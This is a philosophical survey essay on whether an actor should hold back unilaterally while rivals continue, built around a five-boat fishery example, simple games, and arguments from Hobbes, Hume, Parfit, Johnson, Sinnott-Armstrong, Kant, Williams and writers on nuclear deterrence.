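# Unilateral restraint when rivals continue: is it just, or self-defeating?

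## The problem: a limit that binds only one party

Unilateral restraint is a limit that an actor accepts while its rivals remain free of it. For example, a country caps its emissions when its trading partners do not, a couple in a crowded valley stops at two children while the neighbours have six, or a company holds back a product it believes is dangerous while a competitor sells something similar. Philosophers and social scientists have argued since at least the 1960s about whether anyone in that position has a duty to hold back, whether it is fair that they should, and whether it does any good.

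Suppose five boats fish one lake. Each takes 20 tonnes of fish a year, 100 tonnes in all, but the lake can sustain a catch of only 60. An even split would give each boat 12 tonnes. An actor's fair share is what it would have to do if everyone did their part, so here each boat's fair share is to catch no more than 12 tonnes. The owners have no agreement to limit their catch, but one of them cuts hers to 12 tonnes anyway.

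If the other four catch as much as before, the total falls to 92 tonnes. But they may notice the extra fish and catch the 8 tonnes she left. The total then returns to 100, and she has lost 8 tonnes while each of them has gained 2. Or she may find that 12 tonnes does not earn enough to cover the loan on her boat. She goes bankrupt, and the man who buys the boat catches 25 tonnes. The total is then 105, more than if she had never cut her catch.

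These outcomes are all plausible. In *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, the philosopher Baylor Johnson (2003) uses the phrase "use it or lose it" for the logic behind the 100-tonne outcome, in which whatever one user of an open pasture gives up, another can take. He also expects something like the 105-tonne outcome where people live off the resource, because scrupulous users lose their livelihoods to the ignorant, the unscrupulous and those who reasonably doubt that everyone will cut back. His example of the 92-tonne outcome is carbon dioxide. When one person emits less, nobody else gains a reason to emit more, whereas a herder who sees spare grass has a reason to add animals. (A cut large enough to lower the price of fuel might be an exception.) The ecologist Garrett Hardin also thought that voluntary restraint would let the careless replace the careful. In *The Tragedy of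 the Commons*, Hardin (1968) wrote that voluntary taxes "would favor the conscienceless", and he thought the same of voluntary limits on births.

### Effective, futile and self-defeating restraint

Restraint is effective if it reduces the harm the actor meant to reduce, futile if it leaves that harm unchanged, and self-defeating if it makes the harm worse. To classify the three catches this way, we have to know how the harm depends on the catch, and judging by tonnage alone can give the wrong answer.

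Suppose that every tonne above 60 does about the same damage. The five boats start 40 tonnes over. At 92 they are 32 tonnes over, so one owner acting alone has removed a fifth of the excess. That reduces the damage, though the lake is still overfished. Now suppose that the stock collapses at any catch above 60 and recovers at any catch below it. A total of 92 causes the same collapse as 100, so her cut of 8 tonnes makes no difference. No single owner could prevent the collapse, because even if she stayed in harbour all year, the other four would still take 80 tonnes. Even if four of the five owners each kept to a fair share of 12, the total would be 68, still above the threshold.

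| What happens after the cut | Total catch | If every tonne does harm | If only the 60-tonne threshold matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others carry on | 92 | effective | futile |
| The others catch the 8 tonnes | 100 | futile | futile |
| A newcomer takes over and catches 25 | 105 | self-defeating | futile |

The bleak results in the right-hand column assume that everybody knows where the threshold lies, which people who manage real stocks seldom do. If the point of collapse is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100 tonnes, a fall from 100 to 92 has a one in five chance of saving the lake. The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that such chances count. The expected benefit of an act is the possible benefit multiplied by the chance that the act will produce it, so a small chance of a very large benefit can outweigh a modest loss. A sharp threshold therefore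 makes lone restraint futile only when the actor can be fairly sure that restraint won't bring the total below it.

How the others react matters just as much. Displacement is the share of a unilateral cut that others cancel by doing more. It is zero if the total falls to 92, 100% if the total stays at 100, and a little over 160% if the total rises to 105. Above 100%, the cut is self-defeating.

### Three games

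Whether the cut serves the owner's own interest is a separate question from whether it helps the lake. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers three simple models of her position. In each, two players can either restrain themselves or continue. The numbers are payoffs to the player whose choice is in question, and higher is better.

| Game | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Continue alone | Both continue |
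|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. In Parfit's version, each gets two years if both stay silent and ten if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets twelve. Confessing saves each of them two years whatever the other does. In the table, a player does better by continuing whether the rival continues (1 instead of 0) or restrains (5 instead of 3). Both therefore continue and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had restrained.

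In Hardin's explanation of overgrazing, a herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly all of the gain and bears only a fraction of the damage, because the damage falls on everyone. The same is true of five boats that share a fishery. An owner who leaves a tonne of fish in the water loses the whole tonne and gets back a fifth of whatever it adds to later catches. Leaving it benefits the group if it adds more than one tonne, but benefits her only if it adds more than five. Between one and five tonnes, all the owners would gain if they all cut their catches, but each would lose more from her own cut than she got back from it.

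In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If a player's rival continues, the player does better to continue too (a payoff of 2 rather than 0). If the rival restrains, the player does better to restrain (4 rather than 3). Neither player gains by exploiting the other's restraint, but they lack assurance, meaning good reason to expect that enough others will also restrain themselves. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff only if a player thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain.

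In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and if neither swerves, both get the worst result. A player who is sure that the rival will continue should therefore give way, which yields 1 instead of 0, although the rival then gets 4. Chicken is the only one of the three games in which a purely self-interested player would show restraint while the rival continues. A player who expects the rival to give way should still drive on.

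The games also differ in what happens when one player moves first and the other can see the move. In the assurance game, visible restraint gives the rival a reason to follow, and both end with 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival continues anyway and gets 5. In chicken, an early promise to hold back whatever happens hurts the player who makes it, because the rival can then continue safely. People who disagree about whether a country or a company should "go first" are therefore often disagreeing about which game it is in, though they may not say so.

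It can be hard to tell whether a rivalry is a true prisoner's dilemma. Many writers treated the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union as a plain example. Parfit thinks the label may fit secret research, where each side has to choose before it learns what the other chose. He doubts that it fits the building and deployment of weapons, where each side can watch the other and both face the choice repeatedly. If my restraint today might affect yours next year, I can't be certain that continuing serves me better. The same is true in small groups, such as a few nations or firms, or five boats on a lake. In a crowd of thousands, one person's choice is very unlikely to change what most of the others do, and Parfit thinks true dilemmas are extremely common there.

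### Parfit on theories that defeat themselves

Parfit was interested in what these cases reveal about theories of how to act. He calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. The theory that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself is self-defeating in this way in a prisoner's dilemma. If both players follow it, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if neither did.

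Parfit denies that self-interest refutes itself. When two people both ignore it, he writes, "We do better, but each does worse," because each could have gained by continuing, whatever the other did. Self-interest is a theory about what is rational for one person, and it succeeds at that level. It would fail only as a collective code. If people chose what schools should teach on self-interested grounds, they would vote for some version of morality.

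Parfit is harder on ordinary morality, and this part of his argument is more relevant to restraint. Few people who refuse to hold back are simply greedy. A fisherman has children to feed, and a government believes that it should put its own citizens first. Parfit points out that such loyalties lead to the same trap. If each parent catches more fish for the sake of his own children, the stock declines and all the children eat less. Parfit thinks this is an objection to a morality, though not to a theory of individual rationality, because on most views morality answers the question of how we should all act. Budolfson (2024) does not accept that test, and argues in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* that morality too is sometimes self-defeating in just this sense.

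Critics of lone restraint use the word "self-defeating" differently, to describe the 105-tonne outcome, in which one person's cut makes matters worse because of how others respond. In his simplest cases, Parfit assumes that what each person does will not affect what the others do. Both kinds of self-defeat are possible on the same lake, because the five owners defeat their own purposes by all continuing, and one of them may defeat hers by stopping alone.

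Her restraint defeats her purpose if she wanted to save the fish, but not if she wanted only to take no more than her share, because then the newcomer's 25 tonnes would not count as her failure.

### Free riding

An owner who has cut back while four other boats fish as before will probably think of them as free riders. In *The Free Rider Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025), Garrett Cullity distinguishes free riding from a free rider problem. A free rider problem exists whenever each member of a group has an incentive to leave the work of producing a shared good to the others. Free riding happens only when some members do the work and the rest enjoy the result. When all five boats take 20 tonnes, there is a free rider problem but no free riding, because no one has produced a benefit for the others to enjoy. Once she cuts back, whether the others are free riding depends on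 the lake. If every tonne counts, they gain from the fish she left, but if only the 60-tonne threshold counts, she has produced no benefit for them to enjoy.

A free rider often does nobody any measurable harm, so the usual objection is that he acts unfairly by claiming a privilege he relies on others not to take. It is less clear whether that gives the careful owner a claim on her rivals. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Robert Nozick replied with the example of a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. Hart's later defenders prefer the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. The fence is worth far more to each villager than the wood he would have to gather, and nobody can build it without protecting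 everyone. A villager who refuses to gather wood seems to act unfairly.

A healthy lake looks more like the fence than the books. But Hart's principle presupposes a joint enterprise with rules, and one owner acting alone has neither. Johnson draws a similar line. He considers cheating on a working agreement a paradigm of unethical behaviour, but he does not count it as free riding to refuse a sacrifice that nobody else is making and that has no reasonable prospect of success.

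The prospect of free riders also affects whether people restrain themselves in the first place. Cullity's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people dislike being "suckers". They fear derision, feel ashamed and resent those who take advantage of them, and this can stop them contributing even when contributing would leave them materially better off. If humiliation lowers the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to −2 in the assurance game above, the player needs to be more than 80% confident that the rival will also restrain itself, up from two-thirds.

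### Is it just, and does it work?

The lake figures speak to whether restraint works. Whether it is just is a separate question, and one has to add: just to whom?

The owner gives up 40% of her catch while her rivals give up nothing, which looks unfair even though she does no more than her fair share. Her crew and her children also lose income, and they may have had no say. Johnson, who generally regards one-sided cuts as permissible, allows that they can be wrong when they severely deprive innocent people who depend on the one who makes them. Overfishing also threatens people outside the contest, such as those who will need the lake in thirty years. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, uses the term "essentially aggregative harm" for harm that results from many uncoordinated actions. Cullity observes that people who all overuse a resource alike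 may have no complaint against one another, but the generation that inherits the damaged resource can still complain that they took more than their share. So the owner may owe restraint to later users of the lake even if she owes her four rivals nothing.

The two questions can have different answers in the same case. At 92 tonnes, the cut may do some good and still be unjust to a deckhand who lost his job because of it. At 100, it achieves nothing, yet some moralists would say she was obliged to make it anyway. According to Johnson, most people believe everyone should cut back to a level that all could sustain, whatever the others do and however great the sacrifice. He disagrees because he thinks the only reason to cut is to avert the ruin, so nobody has a duty to make a cut that cannot be expected to help do that.

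## The case that no one must hold back alone

Johnson was defending an old idea. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes asked what people owe one another where no government protects them. He thought reason supplies rules for living in peace, which he called laws of nature. For example, people should keep their agreements and claim no liberty they would refuse to others. Another of these laws, which closely fits the lake, is that people who cannot divide a thing should use it in common, without limit if there is plenty and otherwise in proportion to the number who have a right to it. Applied to the five boats, this law requires the even split.

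But Hobbes did not think anyone must keep to such a rule whatever others do. The laws of nature always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, which means people must want them to take effect. They bind *in foro externo*, in outward conduct, only when there is security, which game theorists would call assurance. Someone who behaved modestly and kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himselfe a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruine". The laws exist to keep people alive, so they cannot require such conduct.

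This excuse has limits. Hobbes says that a person who has security that others will keep the rules, and still breaks them, is seeking war. A person without that security still owes an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" towards peace, so the boat owner can't just keep fishing and forget the matter. To the "Foole", a sceptic who would break agreements whenever it benefited him, Hobbes replies that it is reasonable to do your part once the other party has done his. If two owners agree to cut their catches and one goes first, the second can no longer plead that he might be the only one holding back. Hobbes's reason also covers only restraint that threatens ruin, so it fits an owner who would go bankrupt at 12 tonnes much better than one who would only earn less.

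For David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the danger was exploitation more than death. Hume thought that people prefer a small advantage now to a larger one later, and the benefits of fair dealing usually come later. Everyone is therefore tempted to cheat, and each person's cheating encourages the next. My neighbour's example invites imitation. It also gives me a new reason to break the rules, because "I should be the cully of my integrity" if I alone accepted a severe restraint. (A cully is a dupe.)

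Hume was mainly explaining how rule-breaking spreads, which he regarded as a human weakness. He did not quite conclude that my neighbour's conduct entitles me to copy it. His remedy was government, which gives a few magistrates an immediate interest in making everybody comply, though he thought small groups could sometimes manage without it. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. A group of five boat owners is much more like the two neighbours than the thousand people.

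### Johnson's argument, premise by premise

Johnson develops the same thought into an argument about shared natural resources, or commons. It goes roughly like this:

1. No single user takes enough to harm the commons. Only the total does harm.
2. The only reason for a user to cut back alone is to avert the ruin of the commons.
3. No user can reasonably expect a lone cut to avert that ruin, or to help avert it.
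4. So no user has a moral duty to cut back alone.

Users still have a duty to protect the commons, but Johnson thinks they fulfil it by working to set up a collective scheme and then obeying it.

The first premise is true of the lake in the sense that any of the five boats, fishing there alone, could take its 20 tonnes without doing damage. But the other four boats are already taking 80 tonnes, and if every tonne above 60 does damage, her catch adds to it. A critic can reasonably ask why Johnson judges each person's use in isolation when all five boats fish the same lake.

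The second premise depends on the first. If the owner's catch by itself wronged somebody, she would have a reason to stop even if stopping would not save the lake.

Johnson supports the third premise with the "use it or lose it" logic, and adds that all users can see the others face the same discouraging prospect. But protecting the commons requires nearly everyone to hold back. He argues that in the textbook tragedy, the players can communicate only by using more or less of the resource. Real people can also argue, bargain, and set up rules with monitoring and penalties. Someone who only cuts back quietly has given up those means, and Johnson considers this the main reason such efforts fail.

 

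The claim that a lone cut cannot even *help* is harder to accept. Johnson himself gives carbon dioxide as an example where others do not offset one person's cut, and he grants that individual reductions typically contribute "a drop in the bucket", which is still a contribution. The claim holds where others offset nearly all of one user's cut, or where a known threshold is out of reach. Elsewhere, it needs a further argument that very small reductions do not count.

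The positive half of Johnson's view, the duty to organise, is more demanding than it first appears. He calls it an imperfect duty, Kant's term for one with no exact quota of time or effort. Johnson denies that organising is just another sacrifice on which others can free ride, because nobody can seize its benefits in the way that a herder can seize spare grass. Once an agreement works, a herder must obey it even if that is expensive and she suspects that some of the others cheat. Johnson does not expect companies to adopt costly environmental measures that leave them at a disadvantage, but he condemns firms that oppose rules which would bind all of them equally. A company that lobbies against a common limit therefore cannot use his argument to excuse its conduct by pointing to its rivals.

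### The murderer, the poisoner and the pebbles

Johnson tests his argument against three killings. A murderer might reason that he can't stop other people from murdering, so he has no duty to stop either. Johnson answers that every murder has its own victim, so one fewer murder means one fewer death. This seems right, but it shows that his argument depends heavily on the premise that no single user does harm.

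The next example is a poisoner who gives his victim many small doses, each harmless by itself. Johnson points out that the poisoner controls all the doses, so he can prevent the death on his own. That is also a good answer, but it works only because one person gives every dose.

In the third case, many people each throw a pebble onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent person. No single pebble hurts him, and one person's refusal to throw would not save him. Johnson admits that this is much closer to a commons. He looks for a difference in three features of the typical commons: restraint requires a sacrifice, others take what one user leaves, and no collective agreement exists. He accepts that if all three held for the pebbles, nobody would have a duty to withhold one.

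Johnson then supposes that a dictator threatens to imprison or kill anyone who refuses to throw. He would admire those who refuse and tend to excuse those who don't, and he concludes that the danger reduces the duty without removing it. If the dictator instead pays for each pebble, so that others pick up and throw whatever one person drops, Johnson thinks the lost reward excuses very little, unless people need the money to live. He distinguishes the pebble case from grazing and driving mainly by whether an agreement exists. Nearly everyone already accepts that one should not contribute to an innocent person's death, and Johnson says that widely shared moral beliefs function as collective agreements. No such consensus covers grazing or driving, which people could do harmlessly until conditions changed.

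This last reply is the weakest of the three. Johnson contrasts the herder with people who break an agreement that exists *and functions*, but an agreement against stoning is plainly not functioning while a crowd is stoning a man. Someone in the crowd is no more likely to save him by holding back than a herder is to save the pasture, yet Johnson still thinks it wrong to throw. So the fact that restraint is hopeless cannot be enough to cancel a duty. The reply also makes duties depend on public opinion, which is awkward for anyone who objects to a practice before most people do. Johnson says he is only describing how moral beliefs work, not offering a theory of what makes them correct, but the reply seems to need such a theory.

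People still have a strong excuse for carrying on when restraint is hopeless and would hurt them, and no shared rule requires it. This claim is more modest, but it may be all that the boat owner with a loan to repay needs.

### A drive on a Sunday afternoon

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defends a bolder claim, using an example in which restraint requires almost no sacrifice. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he asks whether he may take a petrol-hungry car for a Sunday afternoon drive just for fun. He surveys the moral principles that might forbid it and concludes that none of them shows that individuals must cut their emissions. He allows that staying at home might be morally better, but denies that it is a duty. He writes that our real obligations "are to get governments to do their job" (quoted in Freiman 2024).

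Sinnott-Armstrong's case rests on how little one drive contributes. Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, rejects his conclusion but says that burning a gallon of fuel adds proportionally about as much to the atmosphere as one drop of water would add to a flood a metre deep and more than 40 times the area of Vatican City. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defend the view against later critics. They argue that dangerous climate change is an emergent effect of large quantities of gas and not of the separate molecules, in the same way that oil is slimy although no molecule of it causes its own small part of the sliminess.

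Parfit's point about small chances of large effects seems to offer a reply, since one drive might push the climate past a tipping point. Budolfson, whom Vance quotes, answers that greenhouse gases keep accumulating, so if my drive did not cross the line, somebody else's emissions would cross it at essentially the same time. The lake is different because its threshold applies to each year's catch, so a lasting cut might keep the total below it for good. A lone cut in emissions only delays the crossing, and Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong consider a delay of a fraction of a second morally insignificant.

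Suppose that skipping one drive delays a tipping point by ten microseconds, and that the damage beyond it affects a billion people. Together they avoid 10,000 seconds of damage, or nearly three hours, although each person avoids only ten microseconds. Whether this matters depends on whether harms too small for anyone to notice can add up to something morally important. Parfit believed that people can suffer imperceptible harms, but Vance finds the idea implausible.

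Vance thinks a single drive is wrong even if it does no harm. He starts from one of Sinnott-Armstrong's own cases, in which you join three people who are pushing a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside. The three could manage without you, so your push makes no difference, but it is clearly wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong says this is because you intend the death, while the Sunday driver intends no harm. Vance then changes the case so that everyone pushing wants only some light exercise, though they all foresee that the person inside will die. Joining in still seems wrong, so intention cannot be the whole explanation.

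Vance derives a principle from this. If we foresee that a group activity will cause severe harm, and we can stay out of it without great sacrifice, we should do so unless we have a stronger reason to take part. Sinnott-Armstrong had objected to a broader principle of this kind with the example of an airport where so many people are talking that some passengers can't hear announcements and miss their flights. He says loudly that he wishes everyone would be quiet, and thinks he does nothing immoral because the harm will happen anyway. Vance replies with a version in which the harm is worse. A courier is carrying a kidney for transplant, staff have handed out leaflets warning that the noise will probably do harm, and the patient dies because the courier misses her flight. Vance thinks speaking loudly is wrong in this case, even though one more voice changes nothing.

 

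Many readers will share that verdict, but it supports a limited conclusion because Vance's principle applies only when refraining requires little sacrifice. The principle counts against the Sunday drive, but it does not require restraint from the herder who would lose her living, or from anyone whose emissions meet basic needs. On these cases, Vance and the modest version of Johnson's view largely agree.

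### What contributors owe instead

Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, accepts Johnson's duty to organise and gives a second reason for it. Johnson bases it on a general duty to promote the common good, which a passer-by has as much as the herders do. Kahn adds that the herders, unlike the passer-by, would be contributing to the damage. Negative duties, which are duties not to harm others, can require precautions. Someone who puts on a firework display, for example, must take steps to protect the spectators. Kahn argues that users of a threatened pasture must likewise make reasonable efforts to set up an agreement that protects it.

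On Kahn's account, the owners owe more than bystanders do, and they owe it to the people who depend on this lake, so they can't meet the duty by working for some other good cause. The duty also binds people who deny that they have any general obligation to do good.

Kahn thinks that people probably have a duty not to contribute to a collective harm when the harm is serious, each contribution makes matters worse, there is no moral reason to contribute, and abstaining is not too burdensome. Kahn does not forbid every contribution, because so many ordinary acts contribute to some collective harm that a total ban might paralyse people. A herder, for example, could be certain of not contributing only by removing all her animals, and if she lives off the pasture, she would then lose what the ban was meant to protect.

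She also explains why cutting back alone is usually a poorer precaution than organising. Individual cuts protect the pasture only if almost everyone makes them, while a critical mass of users can establish an agreement and enforce it. Without an agreement, people may not know what their fair share is. A herder with a large family may have a claim to more animals, and one who could easily earn a living elsewhere may have a claim to fewer. The figure of 12 tonnes for each boat is based on an equal split, and the owners might disagree in good faith about whether that is fair.

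Kahn sees that the futility objection also threatens the duty to organise. If the other users are apathetic, a person who campaigns may achieve nothing and end up worse off. Kahn replies that one voice can matter a good deal in a small group. For large groups, she cites Christopher Woodard, who argues that people can have reason to play their part in a worthwhile pattern of action even if others won't. She also cites Shelly Kagan's argument that a small chance of making a large difference can be as good a reason to act as the certainty of making a small one. She acknowledges that some of these replies may also support a duty to cut back alone.

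One citizen among millions has very little chance of changing the law, which is a serious problem for Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong. Johnson's point that nobody can seize the benefits of organising deals with displacement, but not with how little influence one person has. If a slim chance of success is enough to make political work a duty, a drive can't be excused just because its effect is small. A defender could say that political success would do far more good, so an hour of campaigning has a higher expected benefit than an hour without the car. That may well be true, but it shows only that campaigning matters more, and most people could do both.

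Johnson later softened his position. Marion Hourdequin had defended personal emissions cuts as a matter of integrity, and in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011) she also stresses what they communicate to others. In 2003 Johnson had called such cuts permissible and perhaps praiseworthy, partly because they let people try out new ways of living and partly because many listeners suspect hypocrisy in anyone who urges a sacrifice he has not made. In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), he agrees with Hourdequin that people have a duty to reduce their own emissions, but he requires only limited cuts, in service of the main duty to organise. He still denies that anyone must cut to the level that would be sustainable if everybody did the same.

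On the lake, an owner urging the others to accept quotas might have to cut her catch from 20 tonnes to 17 to be credible, still well above her fair share of 12. How much she owes would then depend on what it takes to persuade the others, and hardly at all on how many fish she saves. If nobody could be persuaded, she would seem to owe nothing under the concession.

### Actors large enough to do harm alone

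Johnson expressly leaves out cases in which one user can damage the commons alone, calling them atypical. They may be atypical for herders and motorists, but they are less so for large companies and states.

Size begins to matter before an actor reaches that point. Suppose one of the five owners buys a bigger boat and takes 50 tonnes, while the other four still take 20 each. The total is 130, which is 70 over the limit. She could not wreck the lake alone, so Johnson's first premise still holds. But if she cut her catch to 12 tonnes and the others carried on as before, she would remove more than half the excess. His third premise then fails wherever each tonne does harm, unless the others catch most of what she leaves.

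If her boat takes 70 tonnes, the first premise fails too, because she would overfish the lake even if everyone else stayed in harbour. She can no longer say that her catch is harmless in itself, so her position is closer to the murderer's than to the herder's.

Johnson gave two reasons why the murderer must stop: his act harms a victim whatever other people do, and his restraint prevents that harm. Usually both reasons apply, but under competition the first can hold without the second. If a company withdraws a dangerous product and its customers buy an equally dangerous one from a rival, just as many people may get hurt. Johnson does not discuss this kind of replacement. But a hired killer is still not permitted to kill when he learns that someone else will take the job if he refuses. If that is right, the first reason is enough on its own, and an actor that does harm by itself cannot justify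 it just by showing that a rival would have done the same.

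## The case for holding back whatever rivals do

The hired killer should refuse the job even though somebody else will take it. Some philosophers hold a similar view about ordinary overuse and think the boat owner should keep to her 12 tonnes whatever the other four do, even if her restraint is futile. They give quite different reasons, which apply to different acts. The killer has a victim of his own, so a reason for him to refuse may not apply to the owner.

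### Acting only as everyone could act

Immanuel Kant gave the most general reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that people should act only on a maxim they could also will to be a universal law. A maxim is the policy behind an act, including its purpose. If the owner's maxim is to catch 20 tonnes a year because that pays best, she has to imagine every owner doing the same indefinitely. The policy would then deplete the stock it relies on until nobody could catch 20 tonnes. James Garvey and Casey Rentmeester have used similar Kantian reasoning to argue that individuals should cut their emissions, since not everyone could go on living unsustainably.

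Kant's test does not depend on how much damage a single act does, so it covers acts that are harmless alone. Kant admitted that someone who obeys the moral law cannot count on others to obey it too, but he held that the law keeps its full force even if they don't. Hobbes held nearly the opposite about outward conduct.

Whether the owner passes Kant's test depends on how she describes her policy, though. Suppose she is a conditional cooperator, someone who restrains herself if enough others do. If all five owners had that policy and trusted one another, they would all keep to 12 tonnes and the lake would recover. She can will that, so she seems to pass the test while still catching 20 tonnes. A Kantian could object that five conditional cooperators who don't trust one another will go on overfishing, each waiting for the rest, and that she ought to will a policy of cutting back regardless.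 This shows that it would be better for everybody to have the unconditional policy, but it is less clear that she does wrong by having the conditional one.

The test also seems to count innocent acts as wrong. Someone who shops early on Sunday because the shops are empty could not will that everyone do so, but nobody thinks early shoppers do wrong. Kantians often add that a wrongdoer makes an exception of himself, as a liar does when he relies on other people's honesty. That explains why it is wrong to cheat on a quota that the other boats observe. But it doesn't fit a lake where all five boats overfish, because the owner there takes no liberty that the others give up.

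### Matching private conduct to public demands

Hourdequin starts from the political duty that Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong both accept, and argues that anyone who takes it seriously will also cut their own emissions. On her account, integrity requires that a person's commitments be central to who they are and fit together. Someone who campaigns for emissions limits but burns fuel thoughtlessly has a commitment that governs only one part of their life.

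Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, defends a version of this argument and spells out its exceptions. Al Gore may fly around the country to campaign, because those emissions serve the cause. An activist who already does as much as one could reasonably expect need not do more, and nobody has to give up emissions they need to survive. The duty therefore applies mostly to frivolous emissions, even if each one is harmless. It also applies to people who don't care about the climate, since Hedberg's first premise is that everyone ought to work for a political solution.

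One of Hedberg's examples of failed integrity is a plantation owner who calls for the abolition of slavery while he owns slaves. He is certainly a hypocrite, but he also wrongs the people he enslaves, and he would wrong them just as much if he kept his opinions to himself. The boat owner is more like a citizen who campaigns for a higher income tax but pays only what the present law requires. Most people would not call that citizen a hypocrite, because she wants a rule that binds everybody and has never said that she should pay alone. Likewise, an owner who demands a quota of 12 tonnes for every boat can catch 20 until the quota takes effect without contradicting herself. She lacks integrity only if she has committed herself to sparing the fish.

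Hedberg also argues that personal cuts make campaigners more believable, but that reason, like the one Johnson came to accept, no longer applies when nobody is open to persuasion. Hourdequin's second argument relies less on influence. She questions the sharp contrast between what is rational for one person and what is rational for all, drawing on a Confucian view that people's relations with others partly make them who they are. If she is right, the owner misdescribes her situation when she asks what *her* 8 tonnes will achieve.

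### George and the keener chemist

Restraint can seem right to the person who shows it even when it makes the outcome worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart. George is an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the research will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no scruples and will probably pursue the work with more zeal.

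A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. His refusal is self-defeating in the sense used for the lake. Williams did not dispute the forecast, but he objected to the idea that George is as responsible for what the keener chemist will do as for what he does himself. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the things his life is about, and Williams thought it absurd to demand that he set it aside whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best effects.

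This reason applies to taking part in a project that one deeply opposes, even if one's own part does no harm. But it applies to George because of his convictions. The keener chemist doesn't share them, so Williams's argument gives him no reason to turn the post down, and it can't show that weapons research is wrong. Williams also didn't think that a person's convictions always outweigh other considerations. In his companion example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting traveller, kills one. Williams thought that Jim probably should, but he denied that this was as obvious as utilitarians make it.

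### Refusing to be one of them

In his 1979 essay *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, Thomas Hill asks why anyone should denounce an injustice when the wrongdoers will not listen and the protester may suffer for it. Hedberg quotes Hill's example of an old woman in Nazi Germany who has given the regime no support. She feels she must protest when the authorities enforce new laws against Jews, although her neighbours think her a silly eccentric and she can't expect to influence anyone.

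On Hill's account, she dissociates herself from the group in whose name the wrong is done. Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, sets out what Hill and later writers think this takes. Neither private disapproval nor an empty gesture is enough. Hill counts symbolic protest as dissociation only when there is no opportunity for real opposition. Howard McGary adds that one must usually refuse to profit from the practice, so dissociation usually requires holding back as well as speaking out. Tracy Isaacs thinks that an employee who wants to escape blame for her employer's injustice must act in a way that risks her job.

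Dissociation applies even when a person's own part is harmless, as the old woman's silence would have been, but the person must belong to a group whose practice is seriously unjust. Germany in the 1930s plainly meets that condition. Five boat owners who overfish because none of them trusts the others hardly do, and an owner who announced that she was not like the rest might strike them as pompous. Hill himself thought that constantly proclaiming "I am not one of them!" is self-righteous.

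Others doubt that gestures remove blame at all. Juha Räikkä holds that only opposition with some prospect of success can excuse a member of a guilty group. Zheng objects that dissociation draws attention to who is a good person and away from changing the system. That may well be true of a hashtag, but the objection has little force against the old woman, who had no way to change the system instead.

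### A threat against the innocent

In the 1980s philosophers argued about whether the West should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Each superpower could destroy the other's cities even after a surprise attack, and each relied on that threat to deter the other. A country that disarmed alone would put itself at the mercy of its rival, which makes this case a severe test of any duty to hold back whatever rivals do.

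Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* that the Western powers must disarm whatever the Soviet Union does. The three Catholic philosophers are not pacifists, and they believe there is a serious duty to resist Soviet power by just means. Grisez (1982) had already published the core of the argument in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*. He writes that it is always wrong to choose to kill people who are doing no harm. Deterrence includes that choice, because it depends on a settled will to kill millions of Soviet citizens, including children, if their government attacks. The choice is conditional, and everyone hopes the condition will never be met. Grisez compares this to a terrorist who will blow up his hostages unless he gets his way. He regards the terrorist as a murderer already, even though the terrorist also hopes he won't have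 to do it.

If this is right, deterrence is wrong now, even if no one ever launches a missile. A low probability of launch makes no difference, because it does not change the intention. Lackey agrees on this point, though he otherwise argues very differently. The rival's conduct makes no difference either. Grisez says that two wrongs do not make a right, in reply to people who thought Soviet threats justified American ones.

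Many of Grisez's fellow Catholics wanted a middle position. The American bishops accepted that a nation may not intend to do what would be wrong to do, but according to Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, the head of their drafting committee had ruled out support for unilateral disarmament from the start. A popular compromise was to tolerate the deterrent until both sides could disarm. Grisez answers that people can tolerate someone else's wrongdoing but not their own, because they could simply stop.

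Defenders of deterrence have tried to keep the weapons without the intention to murder, suggesting that the threat may be a bluff and that the president has secretly resolved never to fire. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books reports a reply that seems right. The crews of missile submarines are not bluffing, and the deterrent depends on their readiness to obey.

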